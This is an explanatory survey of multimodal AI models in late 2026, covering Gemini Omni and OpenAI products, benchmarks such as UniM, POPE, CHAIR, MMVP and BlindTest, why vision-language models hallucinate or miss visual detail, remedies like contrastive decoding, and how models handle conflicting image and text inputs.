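Google markets Gemini Omni as a model that can create anything from any input, but so far it mainly creates video. The first version, Gemini Omni Flash, came out in May 2026. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, a user can combine text, images, audio and video in one prompt, and the model returns a video with sound. In one example, the prompt includes a picture, a clip whose lighting effects the new video should imitate, and music that sets the timing. At launch, however, users could supply only voices as audio references. Google promised to add image and audio output later.

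Omni edits by conversation, and each request changes the result of the previous one. Google's example starts with a clip of a violinist. The first request moves the violinist into the setting of a supplied picture, and the next puts the camera over the violinist's shoulder. The second edit is hard because the model has to keep the violinist and the new setting while showing both from an angle that appears in neither the clip nor the picture. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), lists consistency across edits as a known weakness, along with complex motion and accurate text. The model can also change what a person in a video says, but Google has held this feature back while it studies the risks.

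Version 1.1 replaced Veo 3.1, Google's earlier video generator, in the Gemini app and made clips of up to 10 seconds. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that version 1.2, released on 5 November, makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds. Google says version 1.2 also keeps characters and objects more consistent from shot to shot. Only subscribers to the most expensive plan can use it in the Gemini app, though free users get some of its features in Google's video tools.

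A model's abilities also depend on how customers access it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* describes a developer version that accepts text, images and video but not audio, and returns video and text.

The model card's only sentence on architecture describes Omni Flash as a transformer with "native multimodal support" for text, vision, video and audio inputs. It doesn't explain how the model generates video. The description would fit a model that predicts discrete tokens, removes noise inside the same transformer, or passes a condition to a separate diffusion model.

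### OpenAI, Alibaba and Reka

OpenAI divides a similar range of abilities among several models. Its most capable, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and takes in text and images but produces only text, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Other OpenAI models generate images and speech.

| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash | text, images, audio, video | video with sound |
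| GPT-6.2 Astra | text, images | text |
| ChatGPT Images 2.6 | text, images | images, short animations |
| GPT-Live-1 | speech | speech |
| Qwen3.8-Omni | text, images, audio, video | text, speech |

Separate product names show which combinations a customer can buy, but they do not prove that the networks are separate, since two products can share weights.

OpenAI's image models follow the same trend towards editing in steps. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promised better preservation of the people and objects in reference photos over several rounds of changes. Images 2.6 followed in November with animated GIFs and 50% faster generation. Between the two announcements, the number of images made each week with OpenAI's models rose from over 3 billion to 4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

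OpenAI closed Sora, its video product, on 26 April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a broader cut to side projects that used a lot of computing power.

Alibaba and Reka publish more about how their models work, including the Thinker and Talker in Qwen3.8-Omni and the single network in Rho-1. Of the models in the table, Qwen3.8-Omni and Gemini Omni Flash accept all four common modalities, but neither produces all four.

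### Tests of understanding

Tests of understanding, such as MMMU, mostly use questions with known answers, so a program can grade the answers. The computer-vision company Roboflow tests document reading with RF-OCRv2, which splits it into four skills. At its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on transcribing text and 91.8% on putting it into a structured format, but only 75.5% on locating text in the image and 60.9% on extracting a single value. Its overall score of 77.8%, from a single run, ranked 11th of 58.

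This breakdown is more useful than the total because a model that can copy out a whole invoice almost perfectly may still be unreliable at finding one number in it.

Other tests require the model to complete a task instead of answering a question. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, the model must navigate a computer screen and carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The score depends on planning and knowledge of software as well as vision, so a model may fail even when it reads the screen correctly.

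Some audio and video tests leave much more room for improvement than others. Qwen3.8-Omni scores above 90 on VoiceBench, while Molmo2 scores below 40 at pointing at things in videos.

### Tests of generation

Many different pictures can satisfy the same request, so developers can't simply compare the output with an answer key. GenEval's simple checks are objective, but a dull or ugly picture can pass them. An AI grader, as in ImgEdit, covers more qualities, but the result then depends on the grader.

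The third option is to ask people. On Arena, a public comparison site, visitors get two anonymous outputs for the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 50 points therefore means A wins 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 means 64%, so the top model can still lose a large share of its comparisons. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5* reports that OpenAI's image models led the Arena boards for both generation and editing in September. Votes measure which outputs visitors prefer for their own prompts. There is no human score for comparison unless someone enters pictures made by artists.

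Video adds sound, motion and reference material. Google DeepMind's model card lists five abilities the company planned to evaluate: generating video from text, from an image and from references, editing video, and generating images. The card had no results for any of them when Google released the model publicly.

### UniM

All these tests cover one kind of output at a time. *UniM* (Li, Guo and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduces a benchmark of 31,026 tasks that mix modalities in both the request and the answer. The tasks span 30 subject areas and cover text, images, audio, video, documents, code and 3D models. In one task, a user supplies pictures of chair parts, a document with instructions and a 3D model of the finished chair, and asks for a video and an illustrated guide to assembling it.

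Coverage is uneven. Audio appears in 80.5% of the tasks and images in 73.9%, but video appears in 7.5% and 3D models in only 1.4%. The benchmark has 41 combinations of input and output modalities. Six modalities besides text can form 63 sets, which allows 63 × 63 = 3,969 pairings of an input set with an output set. Many of these would make no sense as tasks, but 41 is a small sample of the possible any-to-any tasks.

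UniM measures each answer in three ways. One measure combines semantic correctness ($SC$) with the quality of the output ($GQ$):

$$SQCS=SC\,(0.7+0.3\,GQ).$$

Whatever its quality, a fully correct answer scores at least 0.7 and an answer to the wrong question scores 0. To judge correctness, other models first write captions for every picture, sound and video. A language model then compares the captions with a reference answer and gives a rating from 1 to 5.

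Response structure, the second measure, covers only whether the answer has the right parts. In the strict version, if a task needs three images and one audio clip and a model returns a single image, its precision for images is 1 because that image was needed, but its recall is 1/3, which makes an F1 score of 0.5. Its score for audio is 0. The lenient version checks only whether each required modality appears.

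The third measure, coherence, combines a language model's ratings of how well the parts fit together (80%) and how consistent their style is (20%).

Li and colleagues tested three any-to-any models from 2023 and 2024 and their own system, UniMA. UniMA is an agent that plans an answer and then calls other models, including GPT-5, OpenAI's image generator and Sora 2. The three numbers in each cell are for natural science, social science and general topics, and they cover only tasks whose modalities the system supports.

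| System | Correctness and quality | Strict structure | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-GPT | 6.2 / 13.3 / 4.4 | 2.0 / 1.3 / 2.2 | 24.9 / 21.4 / 28.1 |
| AnyGPT | 11.1 / 15.5 / 17.9 | 12.9 / 14.9 / 12.5 | 41.8 / 32.1 / 43.6 |
| MIO | 15.9 / 21.4 / 21.2 | 1.3 / 4.1 / 3.3 | 52.1 / 51.6 / 60.0 |
| UniMA | 57.3 / 72.7 / 62.2 | 50.8 / 58.1 / 71.3 | 69.1 / 73.8 / 69.8 |

The three older models mostly fail to produce the requested structure. In one task, models are given a video and asked for an illustrated tutorial on painting a butterfly in watercolour. NExT-GPT wrote a paragraph promising an audio guide but made no pictures, MIO produced a single sketch, and UniMA returned eight pictures, each with a written step.

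UniMA's advantage also seems to come largely from planning. When Li and colleagues removed its reasoning module but kept the tools, its strict structure score fell from 52.7 to 16.4, not far above AnyGPT's. (The full system's scores in this experiment differ from those in the table, so it probably used a different selection of tasks.)

The coherence scores warrant caution because each is a weighted average of two ratings, yet some of the published scores fall outside the range of those ratings. On general topics, AnyGPT's ratings are 36.5 and 41.9, but its coherence score is 43.6. MIO's ratings there are 68.3 and 77.7, which should give 70.2 instead of the published 60.0. The corrected score would put MIO slightly ahead of UniMA, whose scores fit the formula.

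The benchmark's main comparison also includes no products from late 2026, so it doesn't show how good they are. The best system in the table depends on Sora 2, so it would now be hard to rebuild as published.

### What a score can hide

**Answers that don't need the image.** A model can often answer a question about a picture from the wording alone. The usual check is a text-only baseline, in which a model answers the same questions without the pictures. On ScienceQA, text-only GPT-4 scored within about eight points of the version of LLaVA trained for the test, so someone who knew only LLaVA's score would greatly overestimate how much the images contributed. Some ScienceQA questions have no picture, which raises the baseline further.

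The gap between a model's scores with and without the image is only a rough guide to how much it uses the image, since it may read from the image something it could also have guessed. Baselines also go out of date because better language models guess better, so a test that required vision in 2023 may require much less of it now. Winoground's paired captions avoid the problem by design.

UniM's butterfly task shows that open-ended tests have the same weakness. The request names the butterfly and the technique, so a system could write a good tutorial without processing the video.

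**Automatic judges.** UniM's judge rates correctness from captions, so anything a caption omits can't affect the rating. According to the supplement to *UNIM*, the image quality score depends on how closely an image's statistics match those of natural photographs, which seems a poor standard for a map or a diagram. Part of the audio quality score falls as a sound gets closer to pure noise, so a faithful recording of heavy rain would probably score badly.

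The top-ranked system, UniMA, also uses GPT-5 to reason and write, while the related GPT-5 mini expanded the set of tasks from human-written examples, captions the images and documents, and rates the written text. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own, which is also a concern when GPT-4 judges LLaVA.

Li and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings and found correlations of 0.974 for correctness and quality and 0.960 for coherence. These are high, but the researchers had chosen the weights in both formulas to agree with human ratings. One system was also far better than the other three, which any sensible judge would notice, so the correlations are weaker evidence that the judge could rank two good systems. The main results don't include scores for people attempting the tasks, so we don't know what a realistic maximum would be.

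**Leaked test items.** If a test question was in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answer. UniM draws on public datasets, YouTube, Reddit and other websites, so its files may have been in a model's training data even where the questions are new. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff is 18 May 2026, and anything online before then could have been in its training data. Companies rarely publish that data, so outsiders usually can't check. The safest tests use material made after the cutoff or kept private.

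Familiarity helps even without a leak, as with LLaVA-1.5's jump on GQA after training on that benchmark's own practice questions.

**Tests that are nearly solved.** OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and GenEval scores for image generators are bunched near the top. Once most models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences come largely from chance and from faulty questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of

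$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1000}}\approx0.0095,$$

or about one percentage point. Two such models would need to differ by about 2.6 points before we could be fairly confident that one was better, assuming independent errors. Many announcements of a new best score rest on less than that.

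## Why do models describe things that are not there and miss things that are?

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in a picture, which researchers call object hallucination, and miss things that almost anyone would notice. Their wrong answers are as fluent as their correct ones. This matters most to people who can't check the picture, such as blind users of captioning software.

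### Counting invented objects in captions

The oldest common measure is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It looks for 80 kinds of object in a caption and checks each one against human labels and captions of the same COCO photograph. One version counts objects and the other counts captions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

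One system described a woman on a cell phone as "sitting on a bench" when there was no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions (person, phone and bench) is not in the image, so its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3, and it counts as one bad caption in $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard metric that rewards overlap with human captions, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54.

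The captioning systems of 2018 invented an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that some early instruction-tuned models did much worse. LLaVA invented an object in 32.7% of captions when asked for a short caption, and in 62.7% when asked for a brief description. InstructBLIP's rate was below 4% with both prompts, but its captions averaged only about eight words, compared with 64 to 91 for LLaVA.

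A model can get a good CHAIR score by saying very little. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting an F1 score alongside CHAIR, because F1 also falls when a caption leaves out objects in the image.

### Asking yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the problem of caption length. The model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 photographs, with three present and three absent objects for each. The absent objects are chosen at random in the "random" set, from common objects in the "popular" set, and from objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture in the "adversarial" set. The adversarial set is the hardest because a model may guess that a picture with a dining table also contains a chair.

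Half of the 3,000 questions in each set have the answer "yes". In the adversarial set, InstructBLIP answered yes to 1,400 of the 1,500 present objects and also to 669 of the 1,500 absent ones. Its scores are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1400+831}{3000}=74.4\%,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{1400}{2069}=67.7\%,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1400}{1500}=93.3\%.$$

F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, is 78.5%. The table compares this with three ways of answering that ignore the picture.

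| Answers | Says "yes" | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 69% | 74.4 | 67.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 50.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

F1 therefore favours a bias towards "yes". A program can reach a respectable-looking F1 of 67 without processing the image. MultiModal-GPT, an early model, answered yes to every adversarial question and got exactly the scores in the second row. LLaVA answered yes 99% of the time and had an accuracy of 50.8%, so its F1 of 67.0 was almost meaningless. POPE results are hard to interpret without the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

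POPE does have advantages. When Li and colleagues reworded the question in four ways, LLaVA's F1 varied much less than its CHAIR score did across four caption prompts. The answers also agreed with the captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions.

The full test now covers three image collections and 27,000 questions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that no single measure of faithfulness has become standard and that researchers usually report both POPE and CHAIR.

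Researchers still often test remedies on models from 2023. In November 2026, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reported average POPE F1 scores of 87.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and 85.6 for InstructBLIP with its remedy applied. The share of mentioned objects that were invented, known as the CHAIR score, fell to 10.0% and 14.2%. InstructBLIP's 14.2% is still far higher than the 2.5% that Li and colleagues measured with no remedy, probably because the newer test asked for longer captions. CHAIR scores from different papers are not comparable, and none of these results show how often the leading models of late 2026 invent objects.

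POPE may also be too easy a test to reveal weak use of the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed 25% to 75% of the image tokens before they entered the language models of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5. Removing a substantial share of them lowered scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark only slightly. This doesn't prove that the models guess, since a chair usually covers many patches and a few may be enough to recognise it.

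### Photographs that CLIP confuses

Many questions about what models miss began with *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which looked for pairs of images that CLIP embeds almost identically although they look different. It selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. People then looked for the difference in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

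The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs of images. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing between two options scores 25% on average. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V trailed people by more than 50 points. A model can score below chance because, as on Winoground, it gives the same answer twice when it can't tell the two images apart.

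The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-style encoders on simplified versions. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two types: colour and appearance, and state and condition. The best encoder averaged 39.3%. An encoder with 5 billion parameters scored 33.3%, while a SigLIP model with 0.9 billion scored 37.8%.

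### Circles, lines and grids

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BlindTest, a benchmark of seven tasks that use drawings simple enough for a young child. The table gives accuracy in percent and lists the two shapes in the overlap task separately.

| Task | Chance | Average of four models | Best model |
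|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33 | 57 | 75 |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50 | 87 | 94 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6 | 79 | 88 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20 | 39 | 66 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20 | 31 | 78 |
| Count nested squares | 25 | 75 | 92 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5 | 47 | 74 |
| Count coloured paths between two stations | 33 | 49 | 58 |

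The four models averaged 58.07% accuracy across the tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 77.84%. All four could usually count five overlapping circles, but with six, the accuracy of every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to nearly zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, perhaps because the Olympic logo has five interlocking circles. GPT-4o's accuracy on grids rose from 26% to 53% when each cell contained a word, as cells in real tables usually do.

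Adding space made most of the tasks much easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on pentagons rose from 78% to 100% as the shapes moved apart. The model could interpret the question and count, so its errors came from the closeness of the shapes.

### Newer models and newer tests

The newest commercial model in the BlindTest paper is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 72.75%. Its long-reasoning version scored slightly lower, at 71.59%. These results are too old to describe today's best models, but similar weaknesses have appeared in several later tests.

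*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on writing that researchers had visually fused. People recognised every item, but no model read more than 20% of the English words, and accuracy on Chinese idioms was typically below 5%. *SemVink* (2025) used more than 1,200 images with hidden text or objects that appear when a viewer steps back, and 11 models scored close to zero. When the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, accuracy rose above 99%. At full size, the fine background texture had taken up most of the models' attention.

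*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (January 2026) tested models on classic visual illusions, then altered the images so that the correct answer changed. Many models gave the same answer as before. A model that has learned from web pages that the two lines in an illusion are equal in length will be right about the standard picture and wrong about the altered one, so accuracy on standard pictures exaggerates its ability to compare lengths.

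Among current commercial models, the closest comparable result is GPT-6 Astra's difficulty locating text in Roboflow's document test. This weakness is milder than those in BlindTest, but it also concerns position.

### Does the encoder lose the detail?

The natural explanation for the MMVP results is that CLIP's encoder discards the detail before it reaches the language model. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-style encoders, did badly on the same types of question as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. But those correlations cover only nine question types, and the images were chosen because CLIP confuses them. The result shows that the encoder can limit performance, but not how often it does.

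To test this more directly, researchers train a small classifier, or probe, on the encoder's frozen output. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes for the line-crossing and two-circle tasks on two small open models. The probes scored at least 99.47% on the encoder's features and at least 99.58% on the features after the connector, so the encoder clearly preserves the detail these tasks need. The full models scored between 33% and 38% on line crossings, which is close to chance, and 73% and 84% on circles.

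The same holds for some properties of three-dimensional surfaces. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-3B judges surfaces from their texture. The model's answers were poor, but probes on its image tokens correctly identified which way a surface curved 96% of the time.

Both successful and failed probes can be misleading. A probe trains on thousands of examples of one task, while the full model answers without practice, so a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that it is easy to use. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) recommends comparing probes against control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself, and cites evidence that probes can overstate how much a model relies on the image. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders, including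 those of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, and compared the results with probes trained on shuffled answers. Its probes used features averaged over all the patches of an image, which can hide information in individual patches.

The encoder seems to be the weak point for spatial layout. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared probes at the encoder, the connector and the language model, and found that spatial understanding was already weak in the encoder and the connector.

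### Does the detail arrive and go unused?

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared encoders with complete models on six tasks that need no outside knowledge. In a typical one, the first picture has a marked point, such as an animal's left leg, and the second has four points labelled A to D. The full model answers a multiple-choice question about which one matches. To test the encoder, a program compares the feature vector at the marked point with the vectors at the four options and chooses the most similar. This needs no training. (Only the depth task used a trained component.)

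They also gave each full model a blank image to see what it would answer from the question alone. The table lists the results, in percent, for models built on DINOv2.

| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Say which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
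| Match parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Match artistic style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the different 3D object | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On four of the six tasks, the full model did little or no better with the picture than without it. DINOv2 was the strongest encoder on five tasks, but the full model built on it was not the best on any of the six.

This comparison is a little unfair to the full model. The program that tests the encoder already has the positions of the marked points, while the full model must find the letters in the image and match them to the answer options. Fu and colleagues also kept the language model frozen while training the connector, and frozen language models are known to make poor use of inserted image tokens. To address this, they tested Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose parts had been trained together, and found the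 same kind of drop, except where InternVL's encoder also did the task poorly.

Looking for the cause, they found that the information remained readable through the connector and most of the language model's layers, and that learned prompts helped only slightly. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on nearly every task and increased its attention to the marked points. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found a somewhat different pattern for outlining objects, where information builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply.

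### How many errors come from unused evidence?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model that answered wrongly already had the right information. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with 7 billion parameters, about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs.

Their probe passes the image tokens inside an object's box through the language model's output layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. For a red traffic light, the score is the fraction of competing colours that rank below "red", so it is 0.75 if three of four do. The probe combines these scores across all layers to decide whether the evidence is present. A similar probe checks whether the object itself is represented.

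It found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Since a probe can be wrong, they also derived bounds on the true share $\mu$:

$$1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{P(M=1)}{P(M_+=1)}.$$

All the probabilities are for questions the model got wrong. $M$ is the probe's output on the original image, with 1 for "evidence present". $M_-$ is its output after the researchers obscure the object, for example by blurring it, and $M_+$ is its output after they highlight it. The lower bound corrects for cases where the probe detects evidence that is not there. On LLaVA-1.6, the probe detected no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published bound implies that it detected none in only about 69% of cases when the object was obscured, so the corrected figure is 1 − 0.156/0.69, or about 77.5%. The lower bound for Qwen2.5-VL is 61.0%.

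The bounds assume that obscuring an object has the same effect as never encoding the evidence. If a blurred traffic light still looks red, the probe's false-alarm rate will appear too high and the lower bound will be too low. The bigger limitation is that the questions are about colours, materials and common shapes, which all have names, and the probe works by looking for those names.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models do much better on things that have names than on things without them, even though probes find enough information in both cases. It suggests that models turn nameable shapes into words and compare the words, so they have no good way to compare unfamiliar squiggles. This may also explain why models struggle with BlindTest, since there is no common word for how close together two circles are.

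### Does the language prior override the image?

A language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer that text statistics make likely. Rohrbach and colleagues tested for it in 2018 by comparing captioning errors with the predictions of two other models, one that used only the image and one that used only the preceding words. In one example, a captioning system mentioned a fork that was not in an image of a plate of broccoli. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model ranked "fork" first. Systems that mentioned more absent objects tended to make errors that matched the word model's predictions.

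Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in instruction-tuned models. About half of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common in COCO, the source of much of their instruction data. Models can also learn to copy errors in instruction data.

Fu and colleagues' test with blank images is more direct evidence, because the models chose A, B, C and D in similar proportions with and without the picture. Fine-tuning the language model brought these proportions much closer to the correct ones on most tasks, but fine-tuning the encoder did not.

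Errors caused by the prior are hard to separate from errors caused by unused visual evidence. A model that fails to use the picture still has to produce an answer, and it can draw only on text statistics. The prior would then determine which wrong answer appears, but it would not be why the model was wrong. The prior overrides the evidence only if the evidence influenced the answer and was outweighed. The five-circle errors could fit either account. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have detected a sixth circle and discounted it, or it may never have separated the circles. Invented objects point more strongly to the prior, since the hardest cases in POPE are absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture.

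### Better encoders and larger images

*Eyes Wide Shut?* also tested a remedy, adding DINOv2's features to LLaVA's. The researchers first blended the two sets of features, then tried interleaving them, so that the language model received a token from each set for every place in the image. The LLaVA benchmark in the table measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Model and image features | Image tokens | MMVP | LLaVA benchmark |
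|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP at 224 pixels | 256 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA, CLIP at 336 pixels | 576 | 6.0 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA, blend with 75% DINOv2 | 256 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaVA, interleaved | 512 | 16.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP at 336 pixels | 576 | 24.7 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved at 224 pixels | 512 | 28.0 | 82.7 |

Blending DINOv2 features with CLIP features improved the model's vision but made it worse at following instructions. Interleaving the features avoided this in LLaVA but used twice as many visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the MMVP score by only 3.3 points and slightly lowered the score on the instruction benchmark. MMVP also favours DINOv2, because the researchers used DINOv2 to select the image pairs. Fu and colleagues' tests did not have this bias, and in those tests a better encoder alone did not produce a better model.

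Using larger images, which more than doubled the number of tokens, raised the MMVP score by half a point. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues likewise found little difference across three image sizes on most tasks. Higher resolution helps models read small print, but the circles in BlindTest were already large, and the hidden pictures in *SemVink* became recognisable only when the images were shrunk.

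### Changing how the model uses the image

Contrastive decoding tries to subtract the language prior while the model is writing. The model scores each possible next word twice, once with the real image and once with a degraded one, and the software combines the scores:

$$s=(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{image}}-\alpha\,s_{\text{degraded}}.$$

Suppose the picture shows a laptop and a cup. After "a laptop and a", the model gives "mouse" a score of 2.0 and "cup" 1.8. When the image is blurred, "mouse" scores 2.2 and "cup" 0.8, because the score for "mouse" depends mostly on which words usually appear together in text. With $\alpha$ = 1, "mouse" falls to 1.8 and "cup" rises to 2.8, so the model writes "cup".

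The method needs no training, but scoring each word twice roughly doubles the computation. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) and *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance* propose more efficient versions. The subtraction can also penalise a correct word, for example when there really is a mouse and it is large enough to recognise in the blurred image. Gains on POPE need to be interpreted with particular care, because a model like InstructBLIP, which answers yes too often, could improve just by answering yes less often.

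Other methods change the attention itself. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) rearranged the image tokens and changed which of them could attend to one another. POPE accuracy rose by 5.48, 7.86 and 6.70 points on the three image collections. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) masked parts of the image to highlight the regions the deep layers already attended to. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training, which supports the view that the evidence was there but underused. Veikherman and colleagues tested this more specifically by increasing attention to the object in question, which corrected errors twice as often when their probe had found the evidence as when it had not.

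### Training on preferences and on patches

In preference training, people or another model compare two descriptions of a picture, and the model being trained learns to produce the kind they prefer. LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained this way, did well on a test that penalises invented details. But a model can also invent less by writing less, so some tests, such as MMHal, have a language model rate how informative an answer is as well as how much it invents.

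Training can also target the image tokens directly. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a patch-level loss to the usual next-token loss. The additional loss raised POPE accuracy after training on 160,000 yes-or-no questions, which is unsurprising because the test questions have the same form. The stronger evidence comes from models trained instead to find objects from descriptions. Their POPE accuracy rose with the additional loss but fell below the original model's with the next-token loss alone, so ordinary fine-tuning on one visual skill can make a model less reliable at another.

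### Cropping and zooming

Reasoning in words alone hasn't helped models much with simple shapes. On BlindTest, the reasoning model QVQ scored 11.65 points below Qwen2-VL, its standard counterpart, and prompting standard models to reason step by step did not help. Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated its miscount of the circles in its written reasoning. A model that reasons before answering could also look again at the part of the picture that matters.

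Some methods prompt a model to imagine zooming in on an image. *SEE* (2026) includes a baseline that prompts a frozen model to name the relevant part of the image, describe it as if it were enlarged, transcribe any text in it and then answer. The model does this three times, writing up to 512 tokens each time, so one short question can take about 1,500 tokens. But the image tokens do not change, so the prompt can only help the model use detail it has already encoded.

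With an actual crop, the software cuts out a region, enlarges it and runs the encoder again. This can recover small print that the encoder lost, but it requires another encoding and more tokens. It also depends on choosing the right region, which is itself a visual task. In the touching-circles task, a crop makes any gap cover more patches, much as extra space did in BlindTest, but it cannot separate shapes that overlap. The hidden pictures in *SemVink* need a smaller version of the whole image, so a model with a zoom tool must also be able to zoom out when needed.

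## What happens when modalities disagree, or the same content arrives in another form?

A chest X-ray may show clear lungs while the note beside it describes pneumonia. A vision-language model that receives both should point out the contradiction, but in tests models usually adopt one version without comment. The version they adopt depends on the model, the question and how the test presents the two sources.

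### A wrong description beside an image

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each question came with a passage of text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong answer, or was an unrelated extract from Wikipedia. Each passage followed a warning that it might contain errors.

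They looked at the cases in which a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. If $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the shares of these cases in which the model, given both, kept to the text or the image, the text preference ratio is

$$\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}}.$$

The table gives results, in percent, for questions about photographs.

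| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Accuracy with a wrong passage | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13 billion | 81.0 | 37.6 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |

Larger language models were misled less often by the wrong passage, but the effect was weaker on documents, where the share of LLaVA-NeXT's answers that followed the text fell only from 87.8% in the smallest version to 82.7% in the largest. This measure leaves out answers that match neither source, and Qwen2-VL lost 35 points of accuracy even though it followed the text less than a third of the time.

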